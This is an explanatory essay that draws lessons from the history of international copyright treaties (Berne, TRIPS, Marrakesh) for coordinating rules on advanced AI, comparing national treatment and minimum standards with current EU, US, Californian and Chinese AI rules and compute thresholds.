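# What intellectual property treaties teach about coordinating international AI rules

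## Why copyright needed treaties, and what an AI agreement would have to do

Between 1886 and 1994, most of the world's states brought their copyright laws partly into line with one another, a process lawyers call harmonization. A handful of treaties obliged members to protect foreign authors, set minimum standards for national law and eventually made trade benefits depend on compliance. This took more than a century and did not produce a single world copyright law. Some researchers and officials now want states to coordinate their rules on advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. Copyright is a useful comparison because it also required governments to control what private companies did at home for the sake of people abroad.

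### A right that stops at the border

Copyright gives an author, or whoever has acquired the author's rights, control over the copying and sale of a work for a limited number of years. It covers the wording but not the facts and ideas, which anyone may use. It is also territorial. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *International Issues*, protection in a given country depends on that country's law. An author therefore holds separate national rights and cannot enforce copyright in a country whose law does not grant it.

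For example, Charles Dickens's short novel *A Christmas Carol* was reprinted in America within weeks. Chapman and Hall published it in London on 19 December 1843, at five shillings. A steamship probably brought the first copies to Boston around 22 January, and Harper and Brothers of New York began selling its own edition on 24 January, with 32 pages, paper wrappers and no illustrations. In February a New York weekly printed the whole text over three issues. The Victorian Web reconstructs this timetable and counts more than ten American publishers that issued the book in Dickens's lifetime.

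Harper owed Dickens nothing because the Copyright Act of 1831 reserved copyright to U.S. citizens and residents, and section 8 left everyone free to import, print and sell anybody else's books. American readers benefited from low prices. *Copying and Copyright* (Varian, 2005) puts the price of *A Christmas Carol* at six cents in the United States and $2.50 in England. The English figure looks too high, since the book's price of five shillings was roughly $1.20 at the exchange rate of the time. Even at $1.20, the English edition was about twenty times the price of the American one, though Varian adds that the American edition was probably a pamphlet and the English one a bound book.

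English law gave Dickens a remedy that the other country's law did not, though it was a poor one. A "reoriginated" version of the story appeared in London shops on 6 January 1844. Dickens's solicitor filed for an injunction two days later, and the court ruled for Dickens. As Mallonee recounts in *A Christmas Carol Goes to Court*, the copiers then declared bankruptcy and left Dickens to pay the costs.

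British law had treated foreign authors little better. *Commentary on International Copyright Act 1838* (Deazley, 2008) quotes an 1824 judge who confined copyright to books printed in Britain, reasoning that Parliament must have legislated "with a view to British interests". In 1838 the government proposed separate agreements with other countries, under which Britain would protect authors from any country that protected British ones. The minister in charge told the House of Commons that one general law was impossible because national copyright laws differed so much. Every negotiation under the 1838 Act failed. France never officially replied. The American minister passed the proposal on to Washington, and eleven years later the Foreign Office could find no sign of an answer. One member of Parliament had foreseen the difficulty. The Paris book trade stood to lose by any such deal, because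 far more English books circulated in France than French books in England.

Later British acts and bilateral treaties did better, but each covered two countries on its own terms, so an author with readers in ten countries needed ten separate arrangements. The Berne Convention of 1886 replaced much of this system with one set of duties that every member owed to every other.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

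A copyright treaty binds states, not publishers, and those states then have to change what their own courts and agencies do. The usual steps are set out in the treaty glossary of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that administers Berne and most other treaties in the field. Negotiators adopt a text, and states then sign it. If a state's signature is subject to ratification, the state is not yet bound by the treaty, but it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the formal act of consent, and the time before it allows a government to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that did not sign can accede later, with the same legal effect as ratification. Many treaties enter into force only once a fixed number of states have consented, and then only for those states. Once a treaty is in force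 for a state, that state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach.

The United States went through all of this with the Marrakesh Treaty, which makes books more available to people who are blind or otherwise unable to read ordinary print. Delegates adopted the text on 27 June 2013, and the United States signed on 2 October. *The Marrakesh Treaty Implementation Act* (2018), from the Library of Congress, explains that Congress had to amend the Copyright Act before the country could become a member. Among other changes, the amendments let authorized organizations exchange accessible copies with other member countries. The treaty entered into force without the United States in September 2016. *United States Becomes 50th Member State to Join Historic Copyright Treaty* (2019), a notice from IMLS, the federal agency for museums and libraries, dates the Senate's approval to June 2018 and the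 president's signature on the ratification documents to January 2019. The government deposited those documents with WIPO on 8 February, and the obligations took effect on 8 May 2019, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Applauds United States Joining the Marrakesh Treaty* (2019). Going from signature to binding law took five years and seven months, for a treaty that the Library of Congress describes as relatively quick work by the standards of international organizations.

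The main copyright instruments are these:

| Instrument | Adopted | In force | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berne Convention | 1886 | 1887 | Secures protection for authors in one another's countries |
| Universal Copyright Convention | 1952 | 1955 | Offers looser terms to countries unwilling to accept Berne's |
| TRIPS (Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights) | 1994 | 1995 | Ties minimum standards to membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) |
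| WIPO Copyright Treaty | 1996 | 2002 | Extends authors' rights to digital technology |
| Marrakesh Treaty | 2013 | 2016 | Requires exceptions to copyright for people with print disabilities |

Many of the treaties on the list were written to fix gaps in earlier ones. Berne had no real means of enforcement, and the International Trade Centre's *Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works* traces TRIPS to that gap. The WIPO Copyright Treaty deals with copying by modern technologies that Berne did not cover, according to the same organization's *WIPO Copyright Treaty*. The treaties also overlap. According to WIPO's *Summary of the Berne Convention*, a WTO member must follow Berne's substantive rules even if it never joined Berne, except those on authors' moral rights (the right to be named, and to object to mutilation of the work). Membership is now close to universal.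 *A Brief History of the International IP Regime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 181 states in Berne and 166 members of the WTO.

### What an agreement on advanced AI would be for

An AI agreement would try to stop developers from building or releasing systems that could do serious damage across borders, such as by helping an attacker make a biological weapon or acting in ways their makers cannot control. It might require developers to test systems before release, protect models against theft, and report accidents promptly. Proposals differ widely on how much of this needs an international body. *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review, sorts 49 of them into seven kinds, including panels that build scientific consensus, bodies that enforce restrictions, and schemes for sharing the benefits of AI.

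*International Governance of Civilian AI* proposes one of the more demanding designs. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify that countries, rather than companies, meet minimum standards of oversight. Members could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and ban exports of specialized hardware to those countries. A country might have to adopt both bans to earn its own certificate. Much as under the copyright treaties, states would answer to one another and each would deal with its own companies.

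National law is not enough because a government can regulate the developers on its territory and the products in its market, but it cannot inspect a data center abroad. If a foreign company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download and run them. A government that regulates alone may also weaken its rules for fear that business will move to laxer countries. An English court had the same limited reach in 1844, when it could stop a London copier but not Harper. A dangerous AI system, however, could spread beyond the country where it was built, while Harper's cheap reprints mostly stayed in America.

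Many people doubt that binding global rules are necessary, and *International AI Institutions* describes several alternatives. Some researchers would rely on national laws to influence AI abroad, either through chip export controls or through the "Brussels Effect", in which companies follow a large market's rules everywhere because running two versions costs more. Many international lawyers hold that existing law, such as human rights law and the rules on state responsibility, already covers AI. Others would adapt existing organizations. The review also reports that American policy has shifted from treaties toward nonbinding agreements. In September 2025, the US government told the UN Security Council that it rejected centralized international control of AI.

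The case for national law is strongest while a few countries control the supply of advanced chips, and it weakens as others learn to make them. Patents offer an early test of whether pressure can work without a treaty. CSIS recounts that American inventors threatened to boycott the Vienna Exposition of 1873 unless Austria gave foreigners better patent protection. Austria granted only temporary protection for exhibitors. Lasting rules came ten years later, when 11 countries signed the Paris Convention on patents and trademarks.

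### Four differences between the two problems

How far the mechanisms of copyright treaties can work for AI depends on who suffers from a breach, whether anyone can undo the harm, whether outsiders can see the breach, and how fast the subject of the agreement changes.

Harper's reprint cost a particular British subject a royalty. Copyright breaches generally have an identifiable victim like this, whose government can complain and can retaliate by withdrawing protection from the offending country's authors. An AI breach may have no particular victim until something goes wrong, and then the damage can fall on anyone, including countries outside the agreement. Retaliating in kind also makes little sense, since a state that responds to one unsafe model by releasing another only adds to the danger. However, the offending state's own people are among those at risk, which gives it a reason for restraint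 that the United States did not have in 1844, when Dickens sold there for six cents.

Money can repair most copyright harm, even very late. In 1994 Congress restored American copyright in many foreign works that had lost it or never had it, so long as the copyright at home had not expired. Compensation often fails in practice, as it did when Dickens's copiers went bankrupt, but it is the right kind of remedy. Money can also compensate for some AI harms, such as those caused by a biased hiring tool. But no payment reverses a pandemic, and nobody can recall model weights once thousands of people have copied them. For the gravest harms, a procedure that establishes fault years afterwards comes too late, so an agreement has to prevent them.

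Verification, the means by which parties check on one another, is a much larger problem for AI than it was for books. A commercial pirate needs customers and so has to sell in the open. Anyone in New York could buy Harper's *Carol*, compare it with the London edition and prove the copying in an afternoon. Private copying is harder to see, and Varian calls the amount of illicit software copying notoriously difficult to estimate, but the copies that cost authors the most tend to be on public sale. A developer that skips a safety test leaves no such trace, and the finished model may look exactly like one that passed. Large training runs need a great deal of compute, the computing power that specialized chips supply, and the data centers that house those chips are hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily see what happens inside them.

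AI also changes too quickly for the pace at which copyright treaties are revised and take effect. Berne's members met to revise it in 1908, 1928, 1948 and 1967, roughly every twenty years, which was often enough to cover film and radio. They have not substantially revised it since 1971, and CSIS notes that any member can veto a change of substance. If states had adopted an AI treaty in June 2020, and the United States had taken as long to become bound by it as it did with the Marrakesh Treaty, it would have taken effect there in the spring of 2026. Its text would have been completed more than two years before ChatGPT existed.

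### What one history can prove

Copyright shows that states with very different laws, including some with good reasons to stay out, can end up under common minimum rules. A single case cannot show how likely that outcome was, and it is weak evidence about causes because so much else changed in the same years. *Does Copyright Piracy Pay?*, by the economic historian Khan, examined copyright registrations, lawsuits and a major publisher's accounts from 1790 to 1920. Its results suggest that the United States gained from piracy, and that the country's choice of copyright law depended on its level of economic development. If that is right, the United States began protecting foreign authors' copyrights in 1891 largely because its interests had changed, and a well-drafted treaty offered fifty years earlier would probably have failed, as the British proposal did.

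Copyright is not a representative case either, because people study it for its success. Governments also tried to harmonize the substance of patent law, including what counts as a new invention, but those negotiations have been on hold since 2008. The copyright treaties are also old, and *International AI Institutions* warns that proposals which draw on organizations founded decades ago may underestimate how far global governance has changed since, with states now more inclined to extend existing rules and bodies than to create new ones.

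The history is most useful when each mechanism is examined separately, because this shows what each one needed to work. The British offer of 1838, for example, needed a partner whose authors wanted British readers about as much as British authors wanted theirs. The offer failed because France was not such a partner. A bargain over AI between a country with leading developers and a country with none would face the same problem.

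## National treatment and minimum standards in copyright

### Treaties made in pairs

After the British offers of 1838 came to nothing, governments kept making bilateral copyright treaties. Prussia had already concluded 32 agreements between 1827 and 1829, according to Friedmann's *Polishing the Golden Rule of International Copyright Protection*. Britain and France reached an agreement in November 1851. Under The London Gazette's *Convention between Her Majesty and the French Republic*, an author with copyright in either country could exercise it in the other "for the same term, and to the same extent" as authors of similar works published there. Britain also lowered its import duties on French books, prints and music.

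France and Britain disagreed most over translations. France wanted authors to control them as fully as originals, but Britain would agree to only five years. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on International Copyright Act 1852*, lists what a French author had to do to get even that. The author had to reserve the right on the title page, then register the original in London and deposit a copy with the British Museum within three months of publication. At least part of a translation had to appear within a year of that, and all of it within three years. The author then had to register and deposit the translation too.

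Two French playwrights tried to meet the conditions for protection in Britain. Their comedy *Frou-Frou* opened in Paris in October 1869. They registered it in London that December and sold the British performing rights for £80. The buyer printed an English version, *Like to Like*, which moved the action to England and left out many speeches. When other producers staged their own translation in Brighton, the buyer sued and lost. The judge called the Brighton version piratical, but held that the buyer had not met the conditions for protection because *Like to Like* was an adaptation rather than a translation.

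Each new treaty could mean more paperwork for authors. The one between Britain and Belgium, which The Gazette also printed, required registration and a deposit in the other country's national collection within three months. In 1884 the Swiss minister Numa Droz pointed out that authors from one country, which had recently concluded 25 copyright conventions, might have to register 25 times. WIPO's *The Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works* (1986) reprints his speech in the conference minutes.

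Meanwhile, in March 1852, France had made pirating foreign works a crime on its territory, without asking other countries for anything in return. Treaties followed quickly, though the counts differ. Friedmann counts 23 in the next ten years, up from four in the previous decade, while IPRMENTLAW's *A French Kiss for International Copyright* cites 57 by 1865. On either count, the decree seems to have made other governments more willing to negotiate, but the result was still a growing number of separate treaties.

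### One code or a few common rules

The push for a single treaty came from writers and publishers. The International Literary Association was founded in Paris in 1878 with Victor Hugo as president. In 1882 it took up a proposal from Paul Schmidt of the German Publishers' Guild to create a union for literary property modeled on the new Postal Union. The association drafted ten articles in Berne in 1883, the Swiss government circulated them, and diplomats met in the city in each of the next three years (Deazley 2008, *Commentary on International Copyright Act 1886*).

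At the first of these conferences, the German delegation asked whether a uniform copyright code for all members would be better than a convention based on national treatment, which requires each country to protect foreigners at least as well as its own citizens. The German delegate Reichardt conceded that an immediate code might be impossible, because some governments had sent no delegates and several were changing their own laws. A Swiss law professor, d'Orelli, replied that copyright laws reflected the character of each people and were still evolving. Lagerheim of Sweden thought a union could work if it did not seek too much unity at the start. The conference put the code aside because some countries would not yet accept one. It recorded its belief that codification would come "sooner or later", but countries have still not adopted a uniform code.

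*Universalism in International Copyright Law as Seen through the Lens of Marrakesh* (2022) calls the two camps universalists and pragmatists, terms it takes from the legal historian Sam Ricketson. The pragmatists won largely because a code would have required every parliament to rewrite its copyright law at once, which was unlikely. In Britain, for example, five attempts to consolidate domestic copyright law failed between 1857 and 1883, and the senior official at the Board of Trade wrote of the subject that "in every corner lurks a wasp's nest". At the 1885 conference, whenever delegates disagreed about a uniform rule, the British proposed leaving the matter to national law.

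Droz told those who wanted more that a treaty between countries whose laws already matched would only record that fact, and that the union existed to bring the laws together gradually. Ten states signed the Berne Convention on 9 September 1886: Belgium, France, Germany, Great Britain, Haiti, Italy, Liberia, Spain, Switzerland and Tunisia. It came into force on 5 December 1887.

*Universalism in International Copyright Law* argues that the pragmatists were universalists of another kind, who cared more about how many countries joined than about how closely their laws agreed. It treats Berne's nearly universal membership as some evidence that the strategy worked. Some former colonies inherited their membership and others joined under trade pressure, which weakens that evidence. But a strict code would probably have kept Britain, one of the largest book markets in Europe, from signing in 1886.

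### How national treatment works

Suppose a citizen of country A publishes a novel there, and a firm in country B prints and sells copies without permission. Both countries belong to the Berne Convention.

The novelist qualifies for protection in B as a citizen of a member state. A novelist from outside the union would also qualify by publishing first in a member state. B's law applies because the firm made and sold the copies there. The novelist sues in B's courts, which award whatever they would award a novelist from B. If B's law gives authors control over film versions, the novelist has that control too, even if A's law does not provide it. If the firm also ships copies to country C, C's law governs the sales there.

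The Berne Convention's main provision covers the rights that national laws "do now or may hereafter grant to their nationals". Including future rights has saved members a great deal of negotiation. If one member's parliament creates a new right for authors, authors from every other member get it on the same day, without a new treaty.

*The International Framework for the Protection of Authors* (Ricketson 2018) explains that Berne governs only how a country treats works from other members. When a novelist from country A sues a pirate there, only A's own law applies, and the convention does not require that law to protect her adequately.

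### Reciprocity and the comparison of terms

The main alternative to national treatment is reciprocity, under which B would protect A's novelist only to the extent that A protects novelists from B. Friedmann distinguishes two forms. In formal reciprocity, each country accepts the treaty's duties because the other does, which is true of almost any treaty. In material reciprocity, the two countries' levels of protection must also match. Friedmann classes the Anglo-French treaty of 1851 as material reciprocity, but its first article gave foreign authors the same term and extent of protection as local ones, which reads more like national treatment.

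Material reciprocity is difficult to administer. A judge in B would have to study A's copyright law before deciding the case, and another country's law for the next foreign author. French delegates made this point in 1884. Under national treatment, judges need to know only their own country's law.

Reciprocity does have the advantage of discouraging free riding. Under national treatment alone, country A can give everyone weak protection while its own authors enjoy strong protection in country B. Under reciprocity, B protects A's authors only as well as A protects B's, so A's authors have a reason to press for a stronger law at home.

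Berne kept some reciprocity on the length of protection, through a rule called the comparison of terms. Suppose country A protects books for the author's life plus 50 years, country B protects them for life plus 70, and a novelist from A died in 1960. Copyright in A expired at the end of 2010, but in B the work of a local novelist who died the same year is protected until the end of 2030. If a firm in B reprints the book from A in 2020, national treatment alone would make the reprint an infringement. The comparison of terms makes it lawful, because B need not protect a foreign work for longer than its country of origin does. The rule applies automatically unless B's law provides otherwise. It does not lengthen protection in A, where a book from B still gets only life plus 50.

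The 1884 conference almost rejected the rule. A committee first split evenly, then adopted it by six votes to three. The German delegates thought it unfair for a work to have longer protection abroad than at home, and Lagerheim made the rule an absolute condition of Swedish membership. Louis Ulbach of France, where copyright lasted 50 years after the author's death, complained that France had offered foreigners more than its own authors received abroad. He predicted that plain national treatment would have made other countries move toward the French term sooner.

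Later events suggest that Ulbach had the incentive backwards. When Congress added twenty years to American copyright in 1998, supporters pointed out that European countries compared terms and would otherwise stop protecting American authors' works twenty years before European ones. If Europe had given American authors its full term, Congress would have had one less reason to extend its own.

### The gap that minimum standards fill

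National treatment requires a country to treat foreign authors no worse than its own, so a country with weak law can comply while giving both little protection. In 1884 Norwegian law did not guarantee a right over translations, so under national treatment alone a French novelist could not have objected to an unauthorized Norwegian translation. A country with no copyright law could have joined and complied while giving foreigners no protection. The delegates saw this problem and agreed to admit only states whose own law protected authors.

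The Berne Convention also sets out some rights itself. Members must give foreign authors at least these minimum standards, but may protect them more strongly. The 1886 text, for example, gave authors control over translations for ten years, whatever national law provided. A novelist from country A can therefore claim in country B both the rights B gives its own authors and any treaty rights that B's law lacks.

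Courts did not always combine national treatment and minimum standards correctly. Before 1908, some Belgian judges held that authors protected by the Berne Convention could claim only the treaty minimum, even where Belgian law gave foreigners in general more. The copyright scholar Vaver recounts that Belgium, with Italy's support, proposed an amendment to overturn this reading. The convention now states that its rules do not prevent an author from claiming any greater protection under national law.

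The minimum standards bind a country only in its treatment of foreign works, so B may lawfully give a foreign novelist more protection than it gives its own. According to *Floors and Ceilings in International Copyright Treaties* (2022), Berne's drafters expected this to be politically awkward and to lead governments to raise protection at home to match. Governments usually have, though it can take a long time. Britain created a translation right for works from abroad in 1852 to carry out its treaty with France, but by Deazley's account, works first published in Britain had no general translation right until 1911. In the United States, American authors must still register a work before suing over it, while foreign authors need not.

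### How the floor rose

Berne's original floor was low, and later conferences raised it.

| Text | Main additions |
|---|---|
| Berne, 1886 | Rights over translation and public performance |
| Berlin, 1908 | Protection without formalities; rights over adaptation and film; life plus 50 years as a norm that members could still depart from |
| Rome, 1928 | Moral rights; rights over broadcasting |
| Brussels, 1948 | Life plus 50 years as a firm minimum; rights over public recitation |
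| Stockholm, 1967, and Paris, 1971 | A general right over reproduction; the three-step test for exceptions to it |
| TRIPS, 1994 | Berne's rules, without moral rights, for all WTO members; protection of software; the three-step test for all exclusive rights |

The rule against formalities made the biggest practical difference to authors. Under the 1886 text, an author who met the requirements at home did not have to repeat them abroad, so one registration replaced Droz's 25, though a court could still ask for a certificate as proof. The Berlin revision abolished the remaining requirement for foreign works, which are now protected automatically in every member country. Ricketson notes that members may still offer optional registration and even reward it, for instance with extra remedies, so long as an unregistered foreign author can enforce the basic rights.

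Ricketson dates the minimum copyright term of the author's life plus 50 years to the Berlin conference, but countries could keep a shorter term until the Brussels revision removed that option. Ricketson finds no clear explanation of why the delegates chose the number, and nothing like the economic analysis that often precedes a change in national law. Yet the minimum term has become one of the hardest parts of the system to change. Members can agree among themselves on more protection but not less, because the Berne Convention permits side agreements only if they give authors greater rights or do not conflict with the convention. Shortening the minimum term would require the consent of every member that votes.

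The Berne Convention had no general right against copying until 1967. All members already prohibited ordinary piracy, so national treatment gave foreign authors most of the protection they needed. A general right was hard to draft because every country also allowed some copying, for example by students or libraries, and no two countries had the same exceptions. A strict right would have ruled out many of these exceptions, but allowing unlimited exceptions would have made the right worthless.

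Negotiators settled on the three-step test, which lets a country permit copying in "certain special cases". The copying must not "conflict with a normal exploitation of the work", which roughly means the ways authors ordinarily earn money from it, and it must not unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. A law that lets a library copy one chapter for a researcher would probably pass. A law that lets schools copy whole textbooks without payment would probably fail, since schools are the market for textbooks. The test does not prescribe the purpose of an exception or limit how many a country may have. Scholars still disagree about whether an exception must pass each step in turn or whether a court may weigh all three together, and the choice can decide a close case.

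TRIPS adopted almost all of the Berne Convention's rules, so its negotiators did not have to write a copyright treaty from scratch. They added most-favored-nation treatment, which WIPO describes as a requirement that any advantage a WTO member gives to the nationals of one country also go to the nationals of all members. TRIPS left out moral rights. A state that belongs to both Berne and the WTO still owes foreign authors those rights, but other states cannot enforce them through the WTO.

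### What stayed national

After more than a century of revision, the Berne Convention still leaves much of copyright law to individual countries. It protects "authors" without defining the term, so ownership varies by country. When an employee writes a report at work, for example, American law treats the employer as the author, while French law generally treats the employee as the author. Berne also leaves open how original a work has to be, how much of it someone must take to infringe, where the line between public and private use falls, and when a company is liable for copying by its customers.

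Most exceptions to copyright in the Berne Convention are optional. Only the right to quote from a published work is worded as compulsory, and *Floors and Ceilings in International Copyright Treaties* reports that European Union law treats even this one as optional. The convention also contains a few ceilings, which limit how much protection members may give. For example, a member may not give foreign authors copyright in the mere facts of the day's news.

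Remedies vary at least as much. Berne leaves them to the country where the author seeks protection. An American court can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone willfully infringes, without proof of loss. Courts in many other countries award roughly what the author can prove they lost. Two novelists with the same treaty rights and the same complaint may therefore receive very different sums, depending on where they sue.

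These gaps made agreement easier because the questions left open also involve other areas of national law. A common rule on ownership would have changed employment law, and a common rule on damages would have changed how courts handle other civil claims. Exceptions for schools and libraries depend on how a country funds education. Copyright ministers had little power over these areas. Foreign authors could also accept the differences. It is inconvenient for a publisher in B to have to find out who owns a French work, but the owner still has rights to sell.

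The Berne Convention's light demands mattered most when governments had to pass the necessary laws. British officials and publishers hoped to use the convention to reform all of British copyright law, but the conflict over Irish Home Rule dominated politics in early 1886 and the larger reform did not go ahead. Britain could still sign that September because a limited act was enough. If the convention had required a uniform code, British authors would have had to wait longer for protection abroad.

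The gaps create uncertainty, and Ricketson does not approve of all of them. Because Australia sets a low bar for originality, some Australian works may get no protection in countries that set a higher one. Still, the negotiators chose sensibly what to leave open. They set rules on matters such as translation, where a weak law would have left foreign authors with nothing to sell, and mostly left the rest open.

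### Equal treatment and AI

National treatment would be modestly useful in an agreement on advanced AI. A government that tests models before release could set harder tests or higher fees for foreign developers and justify the difference on safety grounds. A national treatment clause would require it to apply the same rules to its own companies. This would protect trade and might make strict safety laws easier for other countries to accept.

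A national treatment rule for AI would do very little for people in other countries. Suppose country A requires no safety tests, and a developer there publishes the weights of a dangerous model. A has complied with the rule because it treats domestic and foreign developers alike. Country B has also complied, because it tests every model sold on its market, whatever its origin. People in B can still download the model, and someone in country C can download it and attack them. B's own law can deal with the harm from pirated books sold in B if B applies it fairly, but the law that matters most for the harm from the model may be A's.

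An AI agreement would therefore depend on minimum standards from the beginning, whereas Berne could start with equal treatment and low minimum standards. It also could not copy the legal form of Berne's standards, which govern only how a state treats foreign works and allow it to protect its own authors less. An AI safety standard would have to govern how a state regulates its own developers, which is more intrusive. The nearest model in copyright is the Marrakesh Treaty, whose exceptions for blind readers apply to both domestic and foreign works. Ricketson treats that as a departure from the usual approach, and few governments wanted to oppose the treaty's cause.

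Under mutual recognition, each country would accept an AI model that had passed the tests of the model's home country, which would give developers a reason to seek approval wherever the tests were easiest. The European Union has a similar rule for satellite broadcasts, where the law of the country in which a broadcast originates governs the whole transmission. *Universalism in International Copyright Law* points out that this works in Europe because the members' laws are already similar, and that the same rule worldwide might create "copyright havens".

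Strict national treatment could prevent a country from imposing extra checks on models from countries with poor oversight, because the country would have to treat all developers alike. Copyright's comparison of terms is a precedent for an exception. It lets a country protect foreign works for a shorter time if their home country does. An AI agreement with a national treatment clause would need a similar exception, so that members could be stricter with models from any country that fell below the common standard.

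## What a minimum standard for advanced AI would contain

In 1884 the Berne delegates could compare their national copyright laws and build on what most of them shared. Negotiators of an AI standard at the end of 2026 would have one treaty, a European regulation, American promises and state laws, and several Chinese measures to compare.

### A treaty with a very low floor

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must adopt measures to identify, assess and reduce risks, and they must offer remedies to people whose rights AI systems violate. They must also require testing before first use "where appropriate". As under Berne, a party may protect people more strongly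 than the convention requires.

The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defense, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. Public authorities and companies working for them must follow its principles. For other companies, a state may apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Nearly all developers of advanced AI are private companies, so each state largely decides what the convention requires of them.

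The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed the convention on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland had signed by the end of March 2025. China did not take part in drafting it. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and received none in its first year.

Berne's ten-year translation right of 1886 was at least precise enough for a judge to apply. The AI convention has no comparably precise rule for developers, so a state could comply while requiring little of the companies that build the most capable models.

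### What the large jurisdictions require

The European Union's AI Act is more specific. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs, the individual calculations that chips carry out). Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their data centers. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 adds detail, such as deadlines of two days for reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for reporting a serious security breach.

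Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, so an accident inside a laboratory may fall outside it.

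The United States has no comparable federal law. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found none that applied to systems such as large language models, and legislation has largely stalled since, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, recounts these events and calls the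 result a licensing system in practice.

That episode showed that Washington can stop a model within days, but it gave other countries no written standard to adopt. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September does not give them one either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

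The most detailed American rules are in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report to the state on risks from models they use only internally. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California implements the law to affect AI governance worldwide.

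China regulates AI mainly when a service reaches the public. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Later measures require labels on AI-generated content. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) also lists China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document that covers wider dangers, including loss of control over AI systems.

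| Rules | Risk assessment | Outside testing | Incident reporting | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | States must provide for it | Testing "where appropriate", not necessarily by outsiders | No duty to report individual incidents to other states | General principle of reliability |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Required for models with systemic risk | The code expects outside evaluators in most cases; the Commission can also test | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the code | "Adequate" protection of the model and its data centers |
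| US federal arrangements | Voluntary internal controls | Voluntary government access before release; voluntary audits | No general duty in statute | No general duty in statute |
| California's SB 53 | Required of the largest developers | They must disclose how far they use outside evaluators | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | They must publish how they protect unreleased models |
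| Chinese measures | Security assessment before some public services launch | By the company or a third party, with review by regulators | General cybersecurity rules, within hours for serious incidents | General cybersecurity and data law |

### Where the rules overlap and where they conflict

The European, Californian and Chinese rules all make at least some developers assess risks before the public can use a model, and all require reports of some serious incidents. There is also some agreement on which dangers are gravest. The European code and the Californian law both cover help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control, and China's guidance discusses similar risks. The United States and China have also taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomes this.

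The details match less well. If someone steals the weights of an advanced model, the European code gives the developer five days to report the theft, while California's law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. In China the developer would probably have to report within hours under the general cybersecurity rules. A company operating in all three places can comply with all three by following the strictest rule, so the differences are an inconvenience rather than a conflict, and a treaty could resolve them by setting a single deadline.

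Real conflicts arise where obeying one government means disobeying another. An American export control that bars foreigners from using a model could also bar European inspectors, even though the AI Act promises them access. The rules' political purposes differ even more. China's measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", while the Council of Europe's convention protects democratic debate, and a model answering a question about a banned protest could hardly satisfy both.

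An agreement could leave political content to national law, just as the Berne Convention left open who counts as an author. Inspection is harder to leave out, because a government that doubts another country's testing will want to see the model. The country that owns the model may consider this a threat to its security.

### Writing a rule that someone can check

A lawyer can read a country's statute in an afternoon and see whether it meets a minimum copyright term of "life plus 50 years", but nobody can check in the same way whether the country's AI models are "adequately safe". The answer depends on which dangers the evaluators look for, how hard they try to bring them out, and how much remaining risk is acceptable. The question of acceptable risk is political as well as technical.

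Copyright treaties also contain vague terms, such as the three-step test's ban on "unreasonable" harm to authors. But courts usually apply that test to copying they can examine, while an AI regulator has to judge what a model might do in future.

The current debate about slowing AI development shows how vague terms can hide disagreement. Many people in Washington and San Francisco say they want to "pace" the technology, but Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what the word means or how to do it. States could easily sign a treaty containing such a word and then each do as they liked.

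#### A measurable threshold

The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs is the best-known example. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the threshold. Any inspector with reliable records can do this calculation and get the same result.

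The amount of computing that went into a model doesn't show whether the model is safe, so a compute threshold works better for deciding who must follow the rules than for deciding whether they have followed them.

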